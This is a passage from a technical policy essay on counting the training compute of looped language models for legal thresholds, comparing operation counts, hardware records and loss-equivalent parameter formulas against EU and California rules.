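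Two papers can also report the same average and the same cap but use different amounts of compute if their sampling methods differ. As Prairie and colleagues describe it, the earlier method of Geiping and colleagues always sends gradients through exactly k loops and draws only the number of additional forward loops at random, so the truncated formula applies directly, with B equal to k. Prairie and colleagues instead draw the total number of loops at random and apply the cap afterwards.

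The average number of loops can also change during training. McLeish and colleagues found that they could save compute by starting with few loops and gradually adding more. One schedule they illustrate raises the average from one to 32 over the first half of the run and holds it there, so the average over the whole run is about 24. If we ignore random variation around the scheduled average, each recurrent parameter takes part in about 79 operations per token. Counting the whole run at 32 loops would give 96, an overestimate of 22 percent.

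Their work also shows why a full count has to cover every stage of a model's training. They built one looped model from TinyLlama, an ordinary model already trained on three trillion tokens, and then trained it on about 50 billion more. The original training took about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP by 6ND. The conversion took less than 2 × 10^21, even with 32 loops. Each stage needs its own formula. Counting only the looped stage would miss around nine tenths of the operations behind the finished model.

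Counting is more complicated when the number of loops differs within a batch. Prairie and colleagues draw a separate number of loops for each sequence of text. Sequences with fewer loops start later, so that all finish together. If the software ran the block on sequences that had not yet started and threw the results away, the chips would execute more operations than the formula counts. The researchers report that the method added only 1.8 percent to training time, so there was probably little waste of this kind.

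In other models, the number of loops varies by token. In principle, the same formula works if the averages are taken over all tokens, but it must use the number of loops the hardware actually ran during training, which only the developer can measure. The figure a developer publishes may be different. Easy tokens may stop early when people use the model, even if every token went through all the loops during training. Software may also keep processing tokens that have already stopped, because chips work most efficiently on uniform batches. Schwethelm and colleagues note that the learned gates that decide when a token stops also add some training compute.

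### Preludes without gradients, experts and attention

The truncated formula assumes that the prelude receives gradients. It does in models with input injection, which feed the prelude's output into every loop. McLeish and colleagues point out that this lets the prelude keep learning even when the early loops are detached. If the prelude's output entered only the first loop, detaching the state would stop gradients from reaching the prelude, which would then run only forward, using two operations per parameter instead of six. If half of the example model's 10 billion single-use parameters were in the prelude, the total would fall by 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 4 percent.

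A model like this is unlikely to exist, because a randomly initialized prelude would never learn anything. The exception might be a model whose prelude the developer has already trained and wants to leave unchanged. Input injection seems important even with full backpropagation, at least when training from scratch. When Schwethelm and colleagues removed it from a small model, the final loss was 7.40, compared with 2.79 for the normal version. However, McLeish and colleagues mention another project that converted existing models to looped ones without input injection. The developer's method is worth checking if a model has no injection and uses truncation.

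For mixture-of-experts models, N_once and N_rec should include only the active parameters, which are the ones the model uses on a given token. Suppose the example model's recurrent block stored 30 billion parameters but used only 3 billion in each pass. The count would fall to 60 + 16 × 3 = 108 billion operations per token, or 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP for the whole run.

In a mixture-of-experts model that loops its layers, each loop may select different experts. A token could use the same 3 billion parameters four times, or close to 12 billion different ones once each. The amount of arithmetic is the same either way, so the count should multiply the parameters active in each loop by the number of loops. The 5.4 billion "weight activations" that Thinking Machines Lab reports for Inkling 2 Mini appear to be a count of this kind. If so, the number of operations per token in a forward pass is twice that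 figure, not twice the 3.4 billion active parameters.

The compute for comparing tokens in attention follows the same pattern as the recurrent parameters, with a backward pass costing twice as much as a forward pass. Xiong and colleagues charge 4 × S × d operations per token for each forward pass through a layer, where S is the context length and d the width. With ℓ_once layers in the prelude and coda together and ℓ_rec in the recurrent block, the extra compute per token is

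4 × S × d × [3ℓ_once + (T + 2B)ℓ_rec]

In one run, Xiong and colleagues trained a 919-million-parameter model with eight loops, two gradient loops and a context of 2,048 tokens. The truncated formula gives 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP. Their own figure is 2.8 × 10^20, 19 percent more, and most of the difference comes from attention. They count attention between all pairs of tokens, and counting only the necessary pairs would halve that part.

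Their figure also includes the optimizer's compute, which is no longer always negligible. They used a version of Muon, a recent optimizer that multiplies whole matrices together at every update, and it added between 0.06 and 5.7 percent to the compute of the forward and backward passes. The optimizer's share of the compute shrinks as the model runs more loops, because it updates the shared weights only once per step.

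A few looped models calculate the loss after several loops, not just the last one. The output matrix then runs once for each of those loops, so its parameters should count as repeated. The same is true of the coda if the model uses it to produce the predictions for each loss.

### Reinforcement learning

Developers often continue training with reinforcement learning after a model has learned from ordinary text. The model writes answers to problems, a scoring procedure rates them, and the optimizer changes the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. Writing an answer involves only forward passes, so the cost per generated token is

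2(N_once + T × N_rec)

For the example model, that is 260 billion operations. Training on a token afterwards takes 540 billion, as before. Generating a token therefore takes 48 percent as many operations as training on one, compared with a third in an ordinary model or a looped model with full backpropagation. The share is higher here because truncation reduces the operations needed for training but not for generation.

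With D_gen tokens generated and D_train tokens used for updates, the compute for this stage is

C = 2(N_once + T × N_rec)D_gen + [6N_once + (2T + 4B)N_rec]D_train

If the example model generated one trillion tokens and trained on each of them once, the stage would take 8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a tenth of its earlier training. If the developer used only a quarter of those tokens for updates, the total would fall to about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, and two thirds of that would come from generation, which a count of only the tokens used for updates would miss.

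Some methods add forward passes, for instance to compare the current model's probabilities with those of an earlier version. Each extra pass adds 260 billion operations per token if the earlier version runs the same number of loops. The developer may also use more loops for generation than for updates, in which case each term in the formula needs its own value of T.

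## The case for counting from hardware records

Another way to estimate training compute is to look at the chips and ignore the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula for this, which in words is:

C = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilization

Peak speed is the most operations per second that a chip can perform, as published by its manufacturer. Utilization is the average percentage of that peak that the chips reach. In practice it is well below 100 percent, because chips are idle part of the time while data arrives from memory or from other chips.

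Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how the group fills its database of models, estimates the training compute of ImageGPT, OpenAI's 2020 model. OpenAI reported roughly 2,500 days of training time on V100 chips, whose peak speed is 125 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI assumed 30 percent utilization and got 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

Suppose the developer trained the example model on H100 GPUs, a common type of training chip with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. Suppose also that the chips ran at 40 percent of that peak, a figure known as their utilization. This is realistic, since *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38 to 43 percent for Llama 3.1 on the same chips. Each chip then performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations per hour, so the 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP from the truncated formula would take about 5.7 million GPU-hours, or 24 days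 on 10,000 chips. An auditor who knew only the GPU-hours, the type of chip and the true utilization could calculate the same total.

### Counting without knowing the architecture

The main advantage of this method is that the auditor doesn't need to know how many loops the model ran, how many received gradients, or even that the model was looped. *Dory1.0-4B* (Fishman, Sun et al., 2026) describes a looped model from NVIDIA that changed several times during training. It processed about 4.5 trillion tokens as an ordinary model. For the next 1.5 trillion, it ran between one and four loops, drawn at random, and sent gradients through only the last. About a tenth of the copies training in parallel during that stage always ran one loop, which lowered the average from 2.5 loops to about 2.35. An auditor would need all these details to count operations, but could count from hardware records with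 only the chips, hours and speeds for each stage.

The auditor needs to know the number format, because chips work faster with less precise numbers. Dory's first stage used 4-bit arithmetic for most of its large matrix multiplications, and later stages used 16-bit. NVIDIA's recent chips have a peak speed several times higher in 4-bit than in 16-bit, but Fishman and colleagues report that training ran only about 20 percent faster. Combining the 4-bit peak with a typical utilization would therefore greatly overestimate the compute.

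Chip-hours also give an upper limit on training compute without any assumption about utilization. Reaching the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic would take 2.8 million H100-hours at full speed, so a developer with records of only one million hours is below it whatever the design of its model. The example model's 5.7 million hours would allow up to 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP, so whether it reaches the threshold depends on utilization.

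### Two meanings of utilization

Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, distinguish two kinds of utilization. Hardware utilization is the number of operations the chips perform, divided by the number they could have performed at peak speed. Model utilization has the same denominator, but its numerator is the theoretical number of operations that a forward and backward pass require, however the software carries them out.

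A developer can calculate model utilization from the speed of training, by multiplying tokens per second by operations per token and dividing by the combined peak speed of the chips. For a looped model, the result depends on which count of operations per token the developer puts in. In the example, dashboards with three different counts would show the following for the same 5.7 million GPU-hours:

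| Count behind the dashboard | Operations per token | Utilization shown | Training compute it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored parameters | 240 billion | 18% | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| Truncated formula | 540 billion | 40% | 8.1 × 10^24 |
| All four loops with gradients | 780 billion | 58% | 1.17 × 10^25 |

The last column multiplies the displayed utilization by chip-hours and peak speed. But the dashboard calculated that utilization by dividing a FLOP count by the same two numbers, so the multiplication only recovers the original count. If that count was 6 × 40 billion per token, the hardware method repeats the error of counting stored parameters, even though the result appears to come from measurements.

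Some training runs are inefficient enough to produce a figure as low as 18 percent, though it might make an auditor suspicious. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives that average for the main training stage of an ordinary mixture-of-experts model.

Geiping and colleagues use a third definition of utilization. Their AMD chips had a nominal peak of 192 trillion operations per second, but the fastest matrix multiplication they could measure ran at 125 trillion. They divided by the lower number and reported 41 to 51 percent utilization for their main run. Dividing by the nominal peak gives 27 to 33 percent. Multiplying their reported percentage by the nominal peak on the data sheet would overestimate compute by 54 percent.

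The European Commission asks for "GPU utilisation" without defining it, and assumes 50 percent in its worked examples. At 50 percent, the example model's hours give 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold. Epoch AI's typical range for large runs, 30 to 50 percent, gives 6.1 × 10^24 to 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP. Because of this uncertainty, Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information.

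### Activation recomputation

The two kinds of utilization differ most when the software repeats work to save memory. Activations, the intermediate results that the software keeps for the backward pass, can take up more memory than the chips have. With activation recomputation, also called gradient checkpointing, the software keeps only the input to each layer and runs the layer forward again when the backward pass reaches it. Korthikanti and colleagues estimate that this takes 2 bytes for each number in the input, compared with at least 34 for keeping all the activations.

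Full recomputation adds a forward pass, so an ordinary model needs eight operations per parameter and token instead of six, and training should take about a third longer. Korthikanti and colleagues measured a 39 percent increase in time on one layer of a 22-billion-parameter model. They also developed a selective version, which repeats only the parts of attention that use a lot of memory but little arithmetic. For a model the size of GPT-3, it adds 2.7 percent to the operations.

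In a test with a 530-billion-parameter model on 2,240 chips, their techniques raised model utilization from 42.1 to 54.2 percent. Adding the repeated forward pass to the 42.1 percent gives a hardware utilization of about 56 percent, so the chips were about equally busy before and after, but afterward they spent less of their time repeating work.

Looped models may need recomputation because every loop that receives gradients produces its own activations. The example model stores 40 billion parameters, but its activations take up about as much memory as those of an ordinary 70-billion-parameter model of the same width. If all four loops received gradients, the comparable model would have 130 billion parameters. Truncation and recomputation both reduce this memory use. Le and colleagues call them complementary, and Geiping and colleagues used both. Unlike truncation, recomputation leaves the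 gradients unchanged, but it takes more arithmetic.

*Loop the Loopies!* (2026) disagrees about the memory, reporting that the largest part of activation memory depends on the number of stored layers, not on how many times they run. Halving the stored layers and running them twice let its researchers double the batch on each chip. They used the same recomputation policy throughout, and the result may depend on it, because without recomputation the software would normally have to keep separate activations for each pass.

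The prelude, the coda and two of the loops would each run forward one extra time if the example model's developer recomputed every layer that receives gradients. That adds 2 × (10 + 2 × 30) = 140 billion operations per token to the 540 billion. The total rises from 8.1 × 10^24 to about 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold, although the Commission lets developers leave recomputation out of the count. The increase is 26 percent, less than the usual third, because the loops without gradients don't have to run again.

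At 40 percent hardware utilization, this version of the run would take 7.2 million GPU-hours. Its model utilization, calculated with the truncated formula, would be 32 percent. An auditor converting GPU-hours to FLOPs would get the total with recomputation by using 40 percent and the total without it by using 32 percent. Both totals are correct for what they count, but a log that gives only a percentage does not show whether that percentage includes recomputation.

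### Comparing formulas with measured time

Some papers report chip time alongside a calculated total, which makes it possible to test an assumed utilization. Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, trained ordinary and looped models on small collections of text. They estimated compute as six operations per unrolled parameter and token, leaving out the embedding and output tables, and measured the time on A100 chips. Dividing their estimates by the A100's peak of 312 trillion operations per second gives the last column here:

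| Model | Training text | Estimated compute | Chip time | Implied utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 28.7 million parameters | 10 million words | 1.26 × 10^16 | 9 minutes | 7% |
| Looped, 27.6 million, 16 loops | 10 million words | 1.84 × 10^17 | 21 minutes | 47% |
| Ordinary, 1.22 billion | 100 million words | 7.96 × 10^18 | 17.6 hours | 40% |
| Looped, 124 million, 24 loops | 100 million words | 1.34 × 10^19 | 22.6 hours | 53% |
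| Looped, 404 million, 24 loops | 100 million words | 4.42 × 10^19 | 64.4 hours | 61% |

The two smallest models are nearly the same size. The looped one performed 14.6 times as many operations but took only 2.3 times as long. Assuming 40 percent utilization for both would overestimate the ordinary model's compute about fivefold and underestimate the looped model's by 15 percent. The ordinary model's layers were probably too narrow to keep the chip busy, while the looped model's wider layers gave it more work to do at once. The utilization gap is much smaller among the larger models, but a single assumed value could still be wrong by a factor of 1.5.

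Larger runs show how much the count depends on the details of the records. The Beam model uses 23.4 billion active parameters per token and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says the main training stage occupied 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, each with a peak speed of 2,250 trillion operations per second. Only 77 percent of that time went into training steps that counted towards the final model. The rest went mostly to failures and restarts, and the cluster spent 1.7 days on other work. With the average model utilization of 18 percent, these figures give 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about 8 percent more than the formula. The records are therefore consistent, though Reflection calculated its utilization from the same formula.

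Assuming a standard 40 percent utilization for the full 21.9 days would instead give 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which is three times the formula's total and would put Beam above the European threshold. Utilization fell to 13.7 percent and then 7.7 percent in later stages with longer contexts, so no single percentage would fit the whole project.

The figures that Geiping and colleagues report allow a similar test for a looped model. They used 4,096 GPUs, each running at 52 to 64 trillion operations per second, and processed 1 to 1.2 million tokens per second. That is about 215 billion operations per token, or 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP over 795 billion tokens. Their model has about 1.5 billion parameters in the recurrent block and about the same number in the prelude and coda combined. With an average of 32 loops and gradients computed through eight of them, the truncated formula gives 153 billion operations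 per token, or 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP in total. Attention, recomputation and the output matrix would add roughly another 50 billion operations per token, which would explain most of the difference if the reported speeds include them.

### Who can check the figure

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed 20 ways to monitor or control the use of AI chips. The study found that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on compute figures that developers reported themselves, and that none had an independent technical way to verify them. (The US reporting rules it examined came from a 2023 executive order, since revoked.)

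Cloud providers already hold some of the necessary evidence, because they record chip type, chip-hours, network layout and power draw for billing and fraud detection. Ansari rates this kind of monitoring as ready to use. But each provider sees only its own customers' activity, and a developer with its own data centre has no outside provider keeping these records.

Electricity records offer a rough check on the hours. By Epoch AI's method, an H100 and its share of the servers and cooling draw about 1.4 kilowatts, so the example model's training would use around 8 million kilowatt-hours. A much lower meter reading might point to missing power records or overstated hours. Meter readings would not give an accurate count of operations, and Ansari notes that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

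Utilization is harder to verify than hours. H100s already have counters for floating-point operations that could in principle measure utilization without any information about the model. An auditor would have to check whether the software reading them counts a fused multiply-add as one operation or two. More seriously, NVIDIA designed the counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them weak evidence against a developer who wants to cheat. Purpose-built meters would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

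Until then, an auditor would need several kinds of records from the developer:

- the type and number of chips assigned to each job, with start and end times
- the number format used in each stage
- the tokens processed and the time per step, including restarts and discarded work
- the definition behind every utilization figure, and any counter readings
- the recomputation policy and, if utilization comes from a formula, the number of loops run forward and backward

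The last item removes much of the method's advantage, because it asks for the same architectural details that an operation count needs.

The auditor also has to decide which jobs to count toward the model. *Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates* (2026), a study of truncated training, logged 577 GPU-hours, which it describes as an incomplete subtotal and not a measure of FLOP or energy. In one set of jobs, training took 109 of the 125 hours. Other work can take up a much larger share of a whole project. Xiong and colleagues put the runs behind their published results at 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP, but cancelled runs, reruns and pilot experiments brought the total to about 4.8 × 10^22. A cloud bill for the project would include all of that work, and an auditor would need the developer's experiment records to tell which jobs belonged to the model.

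## The case for counting equivalent performance

Regulators care about training compute mainly because it gives a rough idea of how capable a model will be. If capability is the concern, rules should treat a looped model like an ordinary model that performs equally well, regardless of the looped model's file size or how many operations its training took.

Counting by size, by operations and by performance can give quite different results. Schwethelm and colleagues describe a looped model with 410 million stored parameters and four loops. It performs about as well as an ordinary model with 580 million parameters, but training it takes as much compute as training an ordinary model with a billion. A rule based on operations would put it in the same class as the billion-parameter model, which performs better.

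In this example, 580 million is the looped model's loss-equivalent parameter count, which is the size of an ordinary model that reaches the same loss on the same number of tokens. Papers use "effective parameters" for both this count and the unrolled count, so the two are easy to confuse. For the example model, 6ND gives a total above the European threshold with the unrolled count and below it with the loss-equivalent count.

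### Measuring what a loop is worth

The most detailed evidence comes from Xiong and colleagues, who reported on 592 training runs in October 2026. Their main set of models had between 58 and 919 million parameters outside the embeddings and ran up to 16 loops. Earlier studies tied the number of loops that receive gradients to the number run forward, but Xiong and colleagues varied the two separately, in fifteen combinations.

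A looped model's loss-equivalent size is the size at which an ordinary model trained on the same amount of text would reach the same loss, estimated by interpolating between ordinary models of different sizes. One looped model with 239 million parameters and two loops, trained with gradients through both loops, reached a loss of 2.427. An ordinary model would need about 345 million parameters to match it. Subtracting the 118 million in the prelude and coda leaves 227 million for the recurrent block, which stores only 121 million. Running the block twice was therefore equivalent in loss to having 1.87 separate blocks.

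They then fitted a formula to the results:

N_eff = N_once + g(T, B) × N_rec

g(T, B) = exp[c × (1 − T^−p × B^−q)]

Here N_eff is the number of loss-equivalent parameters, and g is how many separate blocks the recurrent block is worth. The fitted values are c = 1.112, p = 0.237 and q = 1.022. With one loop the bracket is zero and g is 1, as it must be for an ordinary model. With more loops g rises towards a ceiling of e^c, or about 3.04, so if the formula is right, looping can't make a block worth much more than three separate ones. Since q is more than four times p, sending gradients through more loops helps much more than running more loops without them.

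The loss follows from N_eff and the number of training tokens D:

L = E + [A × (N_eff / N_0)^−α + H × (D / D_0)^−β]^κ

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The first term in the bracket shrinks as the model grows, and the second shrinks as it trains on more text. N_0 and D_0 are fixed reference values of 240 million parameters and about 1.07 billion tokens. The other fitted values are:

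| E | A | H | α | β | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.299 | 6.487 | 7.633 | 0.306 | 0.393 | 0.325 |

The formula fits the 230 configurations used to derive it with a typical error of 0.006 nats, the unit of loss when using natural logarithms. When the researchers left out all runs with one loop setting and predicted them from the rest, the error was about 0.009. That is good accuracy within the range they tested, but the ceiling is less certain because they assumed one when they chose the formula. They had reasons to, including earlier signs that the gains from looping level off, but none of their runs reached the ceiling.

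### What performance costs in compute

Take the size of the ordinary model that would cost the same to train, and divide it by the loss-equivalent size. The result shows how much compute the developer pays for each loss-equivalent parameter. The figure is 1 for an ordinary model. For looped models with about half of their parameters in the recurrent block, the fitted formula gives:

| Forward loops | Loops with gradients | Worth of the block | Compute per loss-equivalent parameter |
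|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.91 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.50 | 1.43 |
| 8 | 8 | 2.80 | 2.38 |
| 16 | 16 | 2.94 | 4.34 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.05 | 1.20 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.18 | 1.58 |
| 16 | 2 | 2.29 | 2.34 |

With two fully trained loops, a block performs nearly as well as two separate blocks, so counting operations and counting performance give almost the same result. Beyond that, each doubling of the loops doubles the block's compute but improves performance less each time. At 16 fully trained loops, counting operations would put the model at more than four times its loss-equivalent size.

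### Whether truncation helps

Truncated backpropagation makes each loop less useful but reduces the compute it needs. It helps if the developer has already settled on many forward loops. With eight forward loops, sending gradients through only the last two cuts the compute spent on the recurrent block in half, while the block's worth falls by only 22 percent, from 2.80 to 2.18. Xiong and colleagues estimate that by using the saved compute for a larger model and more text, the developer can reach the same loss with about 34 percent less compute. When they fitted a separate formula to each loop setting, the saving was 33 to 35 percent with eight forward loops and 5 to 11 percent with four.

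Schwethelm and colleagues also found that truncation lowers the loss at equal compute when the number of forward loops is fixed, even though each loop contributes less.

However, truncation is not worthwhile if the developer can also change the number of forward loops. Eight loops with gradients through two use as much compute as four loops with gradients through all four, but they make the block worth 2.18 instead of 2.50. Removing two forward loops saves enough compute for one more backward pass. Under the formula, each such trade increases the block's worth until every loop receives gradients, provided that q is at least twice p. The fitted q is more than four times p.

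Direct comparisons support this result without relying on the formula. Xiong and colleagues trained both versions at five model sizes on about 17 billion tokens each. The model with four fully trained loops had the lower loss at every size, by 0.028 nats at the smallest and 0.009 at the largest. The advantage shrank steadily as the models grew, so it could be very small in a commercial model.

Loops that received no gradients had little effect on the loss. In 24 combinations of model size and training length, doubling the number of loops by adding ones without gradients changed the loss by less than 0.007 nats. The example model has the same ratio, with four forward loops, two of which receive gradients. If its developer dropped the two loops without gradients, training compute would fall by 22 percent, to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and loss-equivalent parameters would fall by 6 percent, to about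 67 billion.

### Looping compared with a larger model

Suppose a block runs T times, with gradients on every pass, and a developer replaces it with T separate blocks that each run once. Training compute stays the same, apart from small terms such as the optimizer's work. But the looped block is worth only g separate blocks, and g is less than T when there are two or more loops. So if the developer can choose any model size, the ordinary model is better at equal compute.

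Two-loop models perform only slightly worse than ordinary models. Xiong and colleagues compared the best model of each kind at three compute budgets. The looped models had 27 to 32 percent fewer parameters, and their loss was higher by 0.008 nats at the smallest budget and 0.001 at the largest. At the largest budget, training the looped model on 8 percent more text put it ahead. Counting by performance would treat the looped and ordinary models as practically the same.

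The formula may slightly overestimate how much the second loop helps. In another test, the researchers trained two-loop models and versions with two separate blocks on the same text with the same compute. The looped models had about a third fewer parameters, and their loss averaged 0.013 nats higher, compared with the 0.003 to 0.004 the formula had predicted.

When the model has to fit in a fixed amount of memory, extra compute can go only into more loops or more training tokens. Xiong and colleagues calculate that, for very large compute budgets C, the best number of loops grows as C^0.24 and the best number of tokens as C^0.76. A tenfold increase in compute would mean about 1.7 times as many loops and 5.8 times as many tokens.

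Prairie and colleagues had already found that loops and text should both grow with compute, with exponents of 0.40 and 0.78, so ten times the compute calls for about 2.5 times as many loops and 6 times as much text. The two studies agree that most of the extra compute should go into text. They differ on how fast to add loops, possibly because Prairie and colleagues always sent gradients through half of the loops and fitted their exponents to smaller budgets, while Xiong and colleagues derived theirs for a limit that no run has reached.

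### A competing formula

Schwethelm and colleagues use a simpler expression for loss-equivalent parameters:

N_eff = N_once + T^φ × N_rec

Each extra loop is worth a full separate block if φ is 1 and nothing if φ is 0. The estimate of φ from 116 runs with up to eight loops is 0.46, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.41 to 0.53. This version has no ceiling, so the block's worth keeps growing as the developer adds loops.

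The next table applies both formulas to the example model, assuming for now that all its loops receive gradients. The last two columns show 6 × N_eff × D, the compute that an ordinary model with the same loss would have used on the same text.

| Loops | Operations executed | Formula with a ceiling | Formula without a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6.1 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| 4 | 1.17 × 10^25 | 7.7 × 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^24 |
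| 8 | 2.25 × 10^25 | 8.5 × 10^24 | 7.9 × 10^24 |
| 16 | 4.41 × 10^25 | 8.8 × 10^24 | 1.06 × 10^25 |

The two formulas disagree even at two loops, where one makes the block worth 1.91 and the other 1.38. This may be partly because Schwethelm and colleagues shortened the recurrent block as they added loops, while Xiong and colleagues kept its length the same. At 16 loops, the model is above 10^25 FLOP under one formula and below it under the other.

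Xiong and colleagues used their own runs to test a version without a ceiling. Its error in predicting 16-loop results from runs with fewer loops was 0.034 nats, compared with 0.012 for the version with a ceiling. This is decent evidence that the gains level off, although the 16-loop models had at most 480 million parameters and trained on fairly little text.

The better evidence on larger compute budgets comes from Schwethelm and colleagues, who trained a four-loop model and an ordinary one with about 20 times the compute of their largest earlier runs. The looped model's loss was 0.061 nats higher, within the range of 0.05 to 0.08 they had found before, so the disadvantage of sharing weights does not seem to disappear with scale.

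### The example model

For the actual example model, with four forward loops and gradients through two, T^−p is 0.720 and B^−q is 0.493. Their product is 0.355, and exp[1.112 × (1 − 0.355)] gives a g of 2.05. The model therefore has

10 + 2.05 × 30 ≈ 71 billion

loss-equivalent parameters. Multiplying by 6 and by 15 trillion tokens gives 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fifth less than the 8.1 × 10^24 it actually used. With truncation, Schwethelm and colleagues put φ at 0.38, which would make the result 61 billion parameters and 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

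Neither figure is reliable, because the example model is far outside the range of both studies. It stores more than 40 times as many parameters as the largest model that Xiong and colleagues trained, and its training text is 150 times as long as the whole collection they drew from. It trains on 375 tokens per stored parameter, while nearly all the runs behind their formula used between 9 and 74. Three quarters of its parameters are in the recurrent block, compared with about half in their models, so an error in g would matter more. They note that they did not vary this share or study mixture-of-experts models.

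### Which performance to match

Models with equal loss can differ in ability. Saunshi and colleagues built a looped model from 12 layers run twice. It would count as smaller than their 24-layer model if judged by loss, but larger if judged by mathematical word problems.

The equivalent size also depends on the benchmark. On Core, the looped 770-million-parameter model that Prairie and colleagues trained would match an ordinary model with about 1.2 billion parameters, judging by a straight line between the scores of their two largest ordinary models. On Core-Extended, it would match one with no more than about 1.1 billion.

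Sometimes no ordinary model matches a looped model's performance. Gülbahar and colleagues studied training on very little text, where larger ordinary models eventually do worse because they fit the training text too closely. With 10 million words of training text, the best ordinary model in their comparison averaged 45.07 on three language tests. A looped model with 27.6 million parameters averaged 46.16 with 16 loops and slightly less with more loops. Making the ordinary model larger would not have closed the gap, so the looped model has no equivalent size on this measure.

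With 100 million words of training text, a looped model with 124 million parameters beat an ordinary model with 1.22 billion on grammar, but did worse on knowledge of everyday concepts and on predicting the last word of a passage. The researchers were trying to get more out of scarce text, not to save compute, so it is probably unsurprising that looping looks better here than in studies with plenty of text.

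The largest published comparison comes from Z.ai, which built looped and ordinary versions of a 30-billion-parameter model while developing GLM-5.4. Maier (2026), in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*, reports that both versions had the same number of parameters and that the looped one used about 10 percent more training compute in total. The scores were:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Ordinary | Looped |
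|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 | Competition mathematics | 19.17 | 30.42 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 47.58 | 56.26 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long texts | 40.33 | 47.67 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 71.65 | 75.05 |
| IFBench | Following instructions | 50.20 | 53.47 |

These gains are large for 10 percent more compute, and they are much larger in mathematics than on the broader MMLU-Pro test, which fits the pattern in smaller models. The looped version's answers were 2 to about 15 percent shorter, and Z.ai suggests that some of the reasoning moved from the written text into the extra loop.

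But we can't tell from this comparison what size of ordinary model the looped one matches, because Z.ai published no results for ordinary models of other sizes. It also didn't give the ordinary version the same amount of compute as the looped one. Maier points out that Z.ai ran the test itself, that the ordinary model's AIME25 score was low to begin with, and that a gain at 30 billion parameters may not carry over to the full model.

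Z.ai makes a much bolder claim for GLM-5.4, saying that its 750 billion parameters match the intelligence of models with 2 to 3 trillion. Maier notes that the announcement included no benchmark scores for the full model. By the formula of Xiong and colleagues, running layers twice makes them equivalent to at most 1.91 times as many parameters, so even if a 750-billion-parameter model looped all its layers, it would match one with only about 1.4 trillion. The two claims don't strictly contradict each other, because the formula applies to loss in small models without experts, and Z.ai may have meant performance on reasoning tests. Still, a rule that relied on developers' own claims of equivalence would be based on little evidence.

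### Equivalent performance in a legal rule

A regulator could measure equivalence directly instead of using a formula, but this would take a very large amount of compute. The interpolation method of Xiong and colleagues needs ordinary models of at least three sizes, trained on the same amount of text. For the example model, these might have 50, 70 and 90 billion parameters. Training each on 15 trillion tokens would take 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP in total, more than twice the compute of the model under review. In practice the regulator would have to extrapolate from small models and decide whose formula to use.

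The rule would also need to specify which ordinary model to compare with. Loss-equivalent parameters are based on an ordinary model trained on the same amount of text, but the example model, like many commercial models, trained on a lot of text for its size. An ordinary model with a different balance of parameters and text could reach the same loss with less compute. Taken at face value, the formula gives the least compute at about 290 billion parameters and 0.8 trillion tokens, or 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. I would not trust those numbers at this scale, but the choice of comparison could clearly change the result by a factor of several.

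φ also depends on details of the model's design. Schwethelm and colleagues found that it rose from 0.46 to 0.65 when they added hyperconnections, which carry several parallel copies of the internal state from loop to loop. With four fully trained loops, that increase would raise the example model from 67 to 84 billion loss-equivalent parameters. Every significant change of this kind would need a new formula, and developers may not publish the changes they make.

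The same weights can perform differently depending on how many loops they run after training. When Prairie and colleagues tested a 140-million-parameter looped model, it scored 7.5 on Core with one loop, 13.5 with four and 14.0 with eight. A rule would have to fix the number of loops for the test, presumably at the highest number that users can choose.

A formula with a ceiling would also leave a large gap in any compute rule. On its 15 trillion tokens, the example model could never count for more than about 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP, however many loops it ran. With 100 fully trained loops, its developer would execute 2.7 × 10^26 operations, well above California's threshold, yet the model would still count as below the European one. That might be right if the extra loops added almost nothing, but the ceiling describes loss, and evidence from Saunshi and colleagues and from Z.ai suggests that looping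 helps reasoning more than it helps loss.

Many things besides looping change how much performance a developer gets from a given amount of compute, including better data and better optimizers. Proposals to regulate "effective compute" would adjust for all of them. Adjusting for looping alone would lower the compute count of looped models because they are inefficient, but not the count of ordinary models that were trained inefficiently.

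Another problem is that a developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, but can measure performance only once there is a model to test. By then, a regulator could test the model directly for dangerous abilities, without first converting its scores into the size of an ordinary model.

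## What the laws and official guidance ask developers to count

The EU and California both set their thresholds in operations used for training, which favours counting the operations executed, but neither law mentions models that reuse their layers. The European Commission's guidance on counting includes a formula that gives the stored count if a developer applies it to such a model. California's law has no formula. None of the laws in force measures a model by the size of an ordinary model that performs equally well.

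### The AI Act

Under Article 51(2) of the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" is greater than 10^25 floating-point operations. The law then classifies the model as posing systemic risk. Its developer (the "provider" in the Act) must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

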